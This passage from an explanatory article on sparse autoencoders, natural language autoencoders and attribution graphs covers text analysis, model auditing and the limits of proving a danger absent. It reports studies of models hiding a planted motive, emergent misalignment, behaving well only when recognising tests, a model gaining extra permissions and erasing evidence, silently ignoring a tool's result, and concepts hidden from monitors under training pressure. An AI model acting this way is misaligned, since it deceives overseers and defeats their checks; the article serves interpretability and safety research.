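5. A cheaper model labels 4,400 unused headline pairs for all 20 named concepts, and a second regression tests whether the labels predict the winner. A concept passes if its p-value is below 0.0025, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 20.

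These SAEs describe texts, so nothing in the result depends on how a language model uses the concepts internally.

Movva and colleagues also proved a bound on how much a bad name can cost. Call the separation S the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

|S(name) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is the smaller of the latent's precision and sensitivity for the name, and q is close to 1 when the latent and the concept are both rare. For a latent with a separation of 0.15, the bound guarantees that the named concept's separation is at least about 0.05 if m is 0.9, but it guarantees nothing if m is 0.8. Fourteen of the 15 concepts that passed the headline test had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, so the bound would be useful only for very accurate names, and most of the assurance comes from the test on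 unused data.

The researchers used the same procedure to predict star ratings from Yelp restaurant reviews and speakers' parties from speeches in the US Congress of 2005–07. They compared it with three other methods. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. BERTopic groups texts into topics, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples. The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses passed.

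| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. All 15 headline findings still passed after the researchers controlled for five findings from an earlier study that used a language model.

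NLParam and HypoGeniC label every training text, so the researchers limited them to 20,000 texts to control the cost, while HypotheSAEs used 200,000 reviews and 114,000 speech excerpts. This difference in training data doesn't explain the result on headlines, where every method could use all the data and the SAE's lead was largest.

### Debugging datasets

Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful for checking the data in their study of harmful intent. One of the latents that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. When they read the examples, they realised that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. A probe trained on this data could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

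Kantamneni and colleagues found similar things without an SAE by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages that scored highest. This takes less work if someone has already trained the probe. When a dataset has several flaws, an SAE probably makes them easier to find because it can separate them, while the probe's top passages may mix them together.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of inspection into a general toolkit. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record every latent's highest value across the tokens. They can then compare how often latents fire in two collections, or look for pairs of latents that fire together unexpectedly. The documents can come from any source, including another model's output.

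They applied the second method to 10,000 examples from the data used to finetune Tulu-3, an open model. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts were correlated with a latent for "hope" in the responses. The researchers read these examples and found maths answers that contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model asked to find correlations in the same data did not find this one.

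The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned the habit, especially for questions that had several parts and involved a character. The habit partly carried over to coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from the same base, never used the phrase. The final claim is based on Tulu-3's responses, so it would hold even if the "hope" latent were badly named or missed many cases.

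Other researchers are extending the approach. *LatentDiff* (2026) uses SAEs to compare collections of millions of images. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a framework from economics, takes its candidate concepts from an SAE trained on outside text, so the list exists before anyone looks at the research data. It then tests all the candidates together.

### Cheaper methods and newer rivals

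Clustering with BERTopic is sometimes good enough. Movva and colleagues built an artificial task in which the right answers were five topics of congressional bills. BERTopic's hypotheses matched the wording of the true topics better than the SAE's did (0.88 against 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1), and its labels were nearly as accurate. BERTopic did badly on headlines, probably because features such as surprise and embarrassment are not topics. A version of HypotheSAEs that proposed only one name per latent cost $0.15 to run on the speeches, slightly less than BERTopic, and 14 of its 20 hypotheses passed.

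Asking a language model directly has worked less well, partly because the model processes only a sample of the texts at a time. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method recovered the correlations, but whether the language model found them depended on the order of the texts. In comparisons between datasets, methods that used only language models also cost two to eight times as much. But these tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may do better.

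Agents are a stronger alternative. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to propose hypotheses and another to test them with statistical controls, and each result informs the next proposal. The system uses no SAE. It found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, and an experiment with a large consumer brand confirmed hypotheses about what makes people sign up and found a large effect. Agents may therefore now be better than SAEs at explaining an outcome in labelled text. But they start from ideas a language model is likely to produce, so an SAE's list could still give them ideas they would not otherwise try.

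### Where known and unknown overlap

Some successful uses of SAEs start from a known concept. Jiang and colleagues searched for texts with a given property, such as "model stuck in repetitive loop". An ordinary embedding search returned a text about repetition, while the SAE search returned one that repeated itself. Across six datasets, the SAE search generally matched or beat the alternatives. The lack of labelled examples, which a linear probe would have needed, explains this success better than the distinction between known and unknown concepts, because the users could already describe what they were looking for.

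Some tasks specify the general kind of concept in advance but not the particular ones. In another test, the same researchers grouped solutions to maths problems by style of reasoning. They kept only the SAE latents whose names resembled "step by step reasoning", and the resulting groups included one of solutions that use "First" and "Then". Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time.

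Even Jørgensen and Hansen's steering study had an element of discovery, since they let the search decide which tags to steer towards.

### False candidates and missed ones

Checking removes many false candidates, but some survive. One hypothesis that passed on the speeches was that Republicans are more likely to say "I ask unanimous consent". Sengupta and colleagues point out that the phrase is associated with being in the majority party, and that the effect reverses in other sessions of Congress. The unused speeches came from the same Congress as the training data, when Republicans held the majority, so they could not expose the problem. Fresh data from the same setting protect against chance patterns and misleading latents, but exposing a confounder like this one takes data from other settings or an experiment.

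Missed concepts are a harder problem because the check is never applied to them. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the speeches, and 33 passed. Those 33 would be most of the concepts that separate the parties if there were 40 such concepts, but less than a tenth if there were 400. The test result would be the same in both cases, because the test covers only the 100 candidates and can't detect concepts that have no latent.

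Small dictionaries can make such gaps likely. One artificial task used an SAE with 32 latents on Wikipedia articles from 69 categories. The right answers were the five most common categories, which should have been the easiest to find. The method identified two exactly and got close to the other three. For example, it proposed New York highways when the category was roads in the northeastern United States. It would probably have done worse on rare categories.

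Larger dictionaries have gaps too. Jiang and colleagues' toolkit uses an SAE with 65,536 latents, but only 61,521 came with names. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Goodfire, which trained the SAE, may have removed many latents for harmful content. An auditor looking for harmful material in a dataset would want those latents.

A concept that has a latent can also be lost when the researcher selects candidates. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) built pairs of text collections with known differences and made the topics of interest rare in one collection. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well each method's hypotheses matched the true differences on those topics.

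| How the hypotheses arose | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model shown a sample of texts | 0.07 |
| Language model shown arbitrary groups of texts | 0.35 |
| SAE, standard selection | 0.39 |
| SAE, selection within topics, with rare topics weighted up | 0.73 |
| Language model shown examples of each true difference | 0.72 |

Standard selection did barely better than describing arbitrary groups of texts, because differences in common topics obscured the ones that mattered. The improved rule used the same latents, so the dictionary already contained the ones it needed. In a second test, each difference reversed direction between two periods and cancelled out overall. Standard selection scored 0.48, and a rule based on effects within each period scored 0.60.

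Both rules require the researcher to say in advance which topics or periods to compare, so discovery still depends on some prior knowledge. Experts also gave higher helpfulness ratings to the hypotheses that only the improved method found on real data (3.1 out of 5) than to those that only standard selection found (2.5). But there were only five hypotheses in each group, too few to support a firm conclusion.

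Low sensitivity also causes some concepts to be missed. If a latent fires on few of a concept's occurrences, it may predict the outcome too weakly for the regression to select it, and then nobody names the concept or labels the data for it. Checking therefore makes an unreliable latent harmless only if the regression selected it.

Researchers can look for signs of missing concepts by predicting the outcome twice, once from the named concepts and once from the full embeddings. If the embeddings predict much better, the list of concepts is probably incomplete or some of the names are poor. A small gap is less informative, because rare concepts barely affect average accuracy.

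## Auditing a model and tracing how it reached an answer

An auditor looks for problems in a model that nobody has yet described, such as a hidden goal. As in the headline study, the auditor doesn't know which concept matters, but here it has to be one the model itself uses. One informative latent is enough to give the auditor a lead to check by other means. Using latents to help explain how the model reached an answer is harder, because every step of the explanation has to be right.

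### A model with a planted motive

Auditing methods are hard to test unless someone knows what there is to find. In 2025 Sam Marks and other researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret motive and used it in an auditing game. The motive was to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting reward-model errors it learned about in training, not just notice an odd habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

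Latents can capture this motive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE explained below, on data that included the made-up documents. One of its latents fired almost exclusively on text about the fictional study. It also fired on all 100 short messages formatted as a chat with an assistant, but on only one without that format. The model had apparently tied the motive to its role as the assistant. The model often added an unrequested verse to poems, which matched a bias it had never practised. Suppressing this latent and several related ones cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

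But these researchers had two important advantages. They knew the secret before they started, and the transcoder had been trained on the documents that described it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests with auditing agents, which are language models that run an investigation on their own. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained without the made-up documents. The first SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data. A real auditor may not have that data, and a real motive might not come from any particular set of documents.

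### A paragraph instead of a list of latents

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool for the same job, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short passages of English instead of a list of latents. One part, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. The other part, the reconstructor, turns z into an approximation of h. Both parts start as copies of the model under study, and training minimises the familiar squared error:

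loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Without this step, the verbalizer produced nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text that let the reconstructor recover the activation. After this training, the NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. An NLA has no fixed dictionary, so its text can mention a concept that has no latent of its own.

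The researchers then had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the auditing game with different sets of tools. Every agent could talk to the target model, and some could also search its training data, read an SAE's latents or read an NLA's explanations. The researchers trained the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not include the made-up documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents with neither won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

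The SAE did not reliably raise the agents' win rate with any set of tools. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward model bias that connected them. The NLA helped the agents find that connection, though it did not help them find many more habits. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show a habit, read the NLA's explanations across the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

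Even with an NLA, the agents lost about six games out of seven. The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE because it began as a copy of the target model, whose weights already held what the made-up documents taught. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy, so the advantage is fair in practice, but the result doesn't show that written explanations are better at extracting a concept from activations alone. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they had found the earlier rules gave too little.

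The choice of layer mattered too. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never mentioned reward models. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

### How far to trust the paragraph

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and that statements which recurred across several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. An auditor can check statements about the text by reading it, but can't check statements about the model's reasoning that way. The verbalizer may also add its own inferences because it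 is a whole language model, whereas an SAE's encoder is too simple to do much of this.

Good reconstruction is as weak a guarantee for NLAs as it is for SAEs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a closely related system whose texts could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, so a text can identify an activation without describing it well. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked NLAs for the small model Qwen3-8B through training. All their test scores rose at first, but the NLAs later got worse at revealing the steps behind a maths answer and the period in which a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving.

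Bazzani and Mossing also found that NLAs can reveal knowledge that a model fails to report. Qwen3-8B was better at naming an essay writer's native language from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the essay itself. An NLA also remains partly useful after its model is fine-tuned. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to fine-tuned models that hinted at a secret word but never said it. The explanations contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

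The safest way to use an NLA is as a source of leads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that pointed to it. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, so their conclusion no longer depended on the NLA's explanations.

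### The latents behind emergent misalignment

SAEs gave a strong lead in a study at OpenAI. Its subject was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in unrelated situations. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning:

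1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that might bring out the bad behaviour, and measured how much each latent's average activation had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents, out of 2.1 million, that had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of its responses incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten latents fired.

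The strongest latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, fired on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm. The likely explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character who is more likely to give such advice, which also makes that character's other behaviors more likely.

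The latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good training data, the latent's activation rose substantially once 5% of the examples were bad, while the usual misalignment test found nothing until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0% for misalignment on the same test.

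The latent's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had ranked the latents by how much they rose in nine of those misaligned models. A later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), provides more independent support. It compared four open-weight models before and after similar fine-tuning and found that latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception had grown stronger. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and could also return misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment.

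Wang and colleagues call this an easy audit. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that produced it and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also brief, so an SAE trained on the original model's activations still worked on the altered one. To make the task harder, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, not the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. But choosing among those 100 by steering requires a way to recognise bad behaviour, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

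The auditors report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. They did not measure the difference, but their impression fits the argument for using SAEs for discovery. Because steering had confirmed the effect of the toxic persona latent, most of the SAE's other flaws did no harm here. But if the dictionary had lacked that latent, the auditors would have missed their best lead.

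### Whether a model recognises a test

System cards are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and Anthropic's have used SAE evidence to study evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A test is misleading if the model behaves well only when it recognises the test. Suspicion of a test sometimes appears in a model's output, but it may also be present without appearing there.

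Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. These representations were also active on a set of emails designed to elicit blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's outputs mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that the representations were SAE latents. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects of suppression in both staged scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior and longer multi-turn audits.

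Suppressing latents is a causal test, so it provides stronger evidence than observing that they fire during tests. The result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on the suppressed latents. But a latent for suspicious content may also protect a model against fraud, so suppressing it could make the model more gullible in general without changing whether it believes it is being tested. Equally strong edits to unrelated latents can show whether steering damaged the model, but they can't distinguish gullibility from lost awareness of being tested.

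Anthropic continued this work in later cards. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE latents for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

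NLAs give another measure of whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the NLA explanation for any of those tokens mentioned a test. By this measure, Anthropic found awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and under 1% in real conversations.

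These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each of the 50 explanations for a response had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, about 26% of responses (1 − 0.994⁵⁰) would count as aware. Sampling can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend the measure only for comparing tests or conditions.

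In such comparisons, the measure moved as they had predicted. It usually fell when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a state representing artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would have moved in the same way. The objection is sound, and it applies to SAE latents too. Both tools show that something inside the model differs between tests and real use, which may be enough for a developer who wants more realistic tests but is not enough to support a claim about what the model believes.

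Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for concealment. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA's explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The model's actions were already visible, so the NLA added a possible motive, which is harder to verify.

### From latents to a graph

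An SAE at one layer can show which concepts are present there, but not how one concept leads to another. Each MLP layer applies a non-linear function to the activation, and an SAE doesn't describe that computation. A transcoder describes it by using a few active latents to predict the MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer but can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the residual stream's values at each layer, the latents' strengths and the predicted output of layer n are

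aₙ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ₙ xₙ)

ŷₙ = W₁→ₙ a₁ + W₂→ₙ a₂ + … + Wₙ→ₙ aₙ

Here W₁→ₙ holds the directions that layer 1's latents write to layer n. As with an SAE, training balances reconstruction against sparsity. In the researchers' tests, these latents did better than neurons on every measure, but Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of neurons can be just as sparse.

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the predictions creates a replacement model. For a small model with 18 layers, the best replacement gave the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. A replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back the prediction error at every layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns,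 which determine what information moves between tokens, at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

They then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible next tokens and the errors. An edge from latent s to latent t has the value a_s · w, where a_s is the strength of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. The edges into a latent add up to its total input, so the graph shows how much each earlier node contributed. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops whenever it reaches one.

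Small gaps in what latents explain add up over several steps. If latents supply 80% of the input at every step and errors supply the rest, about 51% (0.8³) of the influence along three-step paths passes through latents alone. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, latents and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt.

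Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers remove nodes that have little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They also group similar latents by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three latents as one. Grouping solves much of the problem caused by splitting, but it relies on a person's judgement.

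### A rhyme and a sum

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Using the graph, they traced that choice back to latents for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break. This suggests that the model was considering rhymes before it began the second line, rather than looking for one only when it reached the last word.

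The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Changing the planned word worked only at the line break, as the graph predicted, and it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, they inserted latents for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right latents.

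For the prompt "36+59=", the graph split into two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, from "about 36" and "about 60" to "about 92". The other handled the last digits, from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which did not appear in the graph.

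The interventions also mostly agreed with the graph here. Suppressing the latents for either last digit disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate largely intact. With the latents for 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the latents for 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The interventions therefore support the two paths well, but not the exact way they combine.

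Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from that quarter. Some failures result from the method itself. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Because it contains only active latents, it also can't show why something didn't happen. For example, when a jailbreak got Claude to begin writing instructions for a bomb, the graph didn't show why the refusal latents had stayed inactive.

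### Testing a trace

Adding the errors back guarantees that the corrected model matches the original model's output, so this agreement is no evidence for the graph. The useful test is to make the same edit to both models and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after the edit, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The mismatch grew over further layers, and the size of the effects could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Individual links were more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another and the measured effect of removing the first latent.

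A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out real steps. When a model was asked to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path through latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the whole path to latents in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but the original model may have needed those steps, in which case the graph is wrong about how the model computes its answer.

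An explanation of an answer therefore needs two kinds of support. Its latents should reproduce most of the behaviour without much help from error nodes, which is behaviour preservation applied to the traced path. Changing each step should also change the later steps and the answer as predicted. In their experiments, Lindsey and colleagues applied edits in a way that forced some effects on later latents to agree with the graph, so those effects do not confirm it. They regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence, since the set-up does not force those to match the prediction.

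Their clearest test of an intermediate step used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph had a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the latents for Texas and activated latents for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas straight to Austin would not have produced that answer, although the graph showed that Claude also had one.

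NLA explanations can meet part of this standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, turned the original and edited versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. But a single explanation describes one activation and doesn't show how the model got from one step to the next. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

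An NLA's explanations can suggest how a model reached an answer, and an attribution graph can then provide evidence about the path it took. In another test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph then showed that a latent for numbers ending in 91, active on the original problem, influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

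Missing latents are a bigger problem when explaining an answer than when looking for a lead. An auditor looking for a lead can try another layer, SAE or tool, and needs only one to work. An explanation has to account for the whole path, and an error node with a large influence may contain the most important step. Instability is less serious, because a path that passes its tests is still good evidence about the model even if a new transcoder would divide it into different latents.

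## Showing that a danger is absent

Showing that a model has no hidden goal, or never acts on a plan to deceive, requires latents for everything dangerous the model might do, while explaining one answer requires only latents for the steps behind it. Enumerative safety, the most ambitious hope for SAEs, was that researchers could use them to list everything a model represents, find nothing dangerous on the list, and conclude that the model is safe.

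The plan is older than the SAEs meant to carry it out. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* finds it in two earlier works from Anthropic, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), and in papers that built on them. It expresses doubt that the plan is a good one unless a strong version of the feature hypothesis is true, roughly that everything a model computes with breaks down into separate concepts. It argues that this version is probably false, though weaker ones are probably true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar hope, that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, rather than only discover them by trial as they do now, and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has.

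The simplest form of the plan fails because every capable model has dangerous items on its list. Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for deception and bioweapons, and a model needs a concept of deception to follow the plot of many novels. The auditor therefore has to show that the concept played no part in what the model did. Even that may not be enough. The textbook chapter *Critiques of Interpretability* objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than from individual features. For example, a model could help with a cyberattack through a series of steps that each involve only ordinary concepts, such as file permissions and scheduled tasks.

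### What the argument assumes

Suppose an auditor watches the latents for a dangerous concept, sees none of them fire in any test, and concludes that the danger is absent. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

1. The dictionary has a latent, or a group of latents, for the concept.
2. Those latents fire when the concept is present.
3. Their names are right, so the auditor is watching the correct ones.
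4. The test inputs cover the situations the model will meet in use.
5. Training has not hidden the concept from the SAE.

Five independent premises that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all being true. For current SAEs, several of the premises would be less than 90% likely.

**Completeness.** Nobody has shown that any SAE's dictionary is complete, and Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE lacks features for some London boroughs. Very rare concepts and non-linear codes are even more likely to be missing. Neither the usual scores nor the predictive certificate would reveal such gaps. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

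If no latent in the dictionary represents a danger, an auditor can't use the dictionary to show that the danger is absent. The auditor would see the same thing whether the danger was there or not, and running more tests wouldn't help.

An auditor can partly avoid this problem when checking a single answer. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes how the error node in a circuit can reveal that an SAE has missed something relevant. If that node has little influence on the answer, a missing concept is unlikely to have driven it. But the auditor would have to repeat the check for every answer, and error nodes often have a large influence.

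**Sensitivity.** Low sensitivity is less of a problem if a latent's misses are random. Suppose a deceptive plan is present on 20 tokens and the latent has an independent 50% chance of firing on each. The chance that it misses all 20 is about one in a million. Absorption can make the misses systematic. For example, it could keep a general deception latent inactive on all 20 tokens of every financial lie. Monitoring a group of latents helps, provided the auditor knows which latents belong in it.

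If one in a thousand of the roughly 12 million working latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE had the wrong name, 12,000 latents would be misnamed. Someone reading the list of names for biological threats would skip a latent like the "flowers" one that also fired on viral replication. With errors like this, reading the list can't show that a danger is absent. Wrong names matter much less if the auditor chooses latents by seeing which ones fire on dangerous text, as Ashuach and colleagues did, but this requires examples of the danger.

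A low rate of misaligned behaviour on test inputs may not carry over to real use, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The 0% was clearly not an estimate of how the model behaves in real use. The 8% isn't one either, because the vector only partly removed the awareness and steering can have side effects.

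Tests that cover too few situations cannot establish that a danger will be absent in all future use, but they can still support a narrower claim about situations like the tested ones. Ordinary behavioural tests have the same problem, so it is not a reason to prefer them to an SAE.

**Hiding.** Penalising a model during training whenever its deception latent fires can backfire. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains why, using a linear probe for cats. If the model stores "cat" in one direction and training penalises that direction, the model can come to store "cat" somewhere else, where it can still use the concept without the penalty. This can happen without any intention to evade, because training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty with the least loss of reward. When deception earns reward, moving the concept may lose less reward than giving it up.

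If training has pushed a latent towards inactivity, its inactivity is no longer evidence that the danger is absent, and earlier measurements of its sensitivity no longer apply. Something similar seems to happen when developers try to remove knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They used neurons instead of SAEs, but the same lesson applies to auditors who use SAEs. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the SAE out of training. Repeatedly discarding versions of a model because their SAE readings look bad would bring back some of the same pressure.

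### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of dangerous cases. The chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tests produce no misses, they support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%. Supporting a claim that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a miss. A single miss among those 3 million raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 1.6 in a million.

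Each of these tests needs a case in which the danger is present, and nobody has 3 million realistic examples of a language model deceiving its users. The tests also have to be independent, so a team can't use the easiest way of producing them, which is to reword a few scenarios many times. If a language model rewords each of 30 scenarios 100 times and the result depends only on the scenario, the team has 30 independent tests, not 3,000, and the bound is about 10%.

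A team can also run the detector on ordinary traffic, where inputs are plentiful, and count alarms. This bounds how often the danger occurs. If the detector catches a fraction s of dangerous cases and raises no alarm on n inputs, the 95% upper bound on the danger's frequency is about

3 / (s · n)

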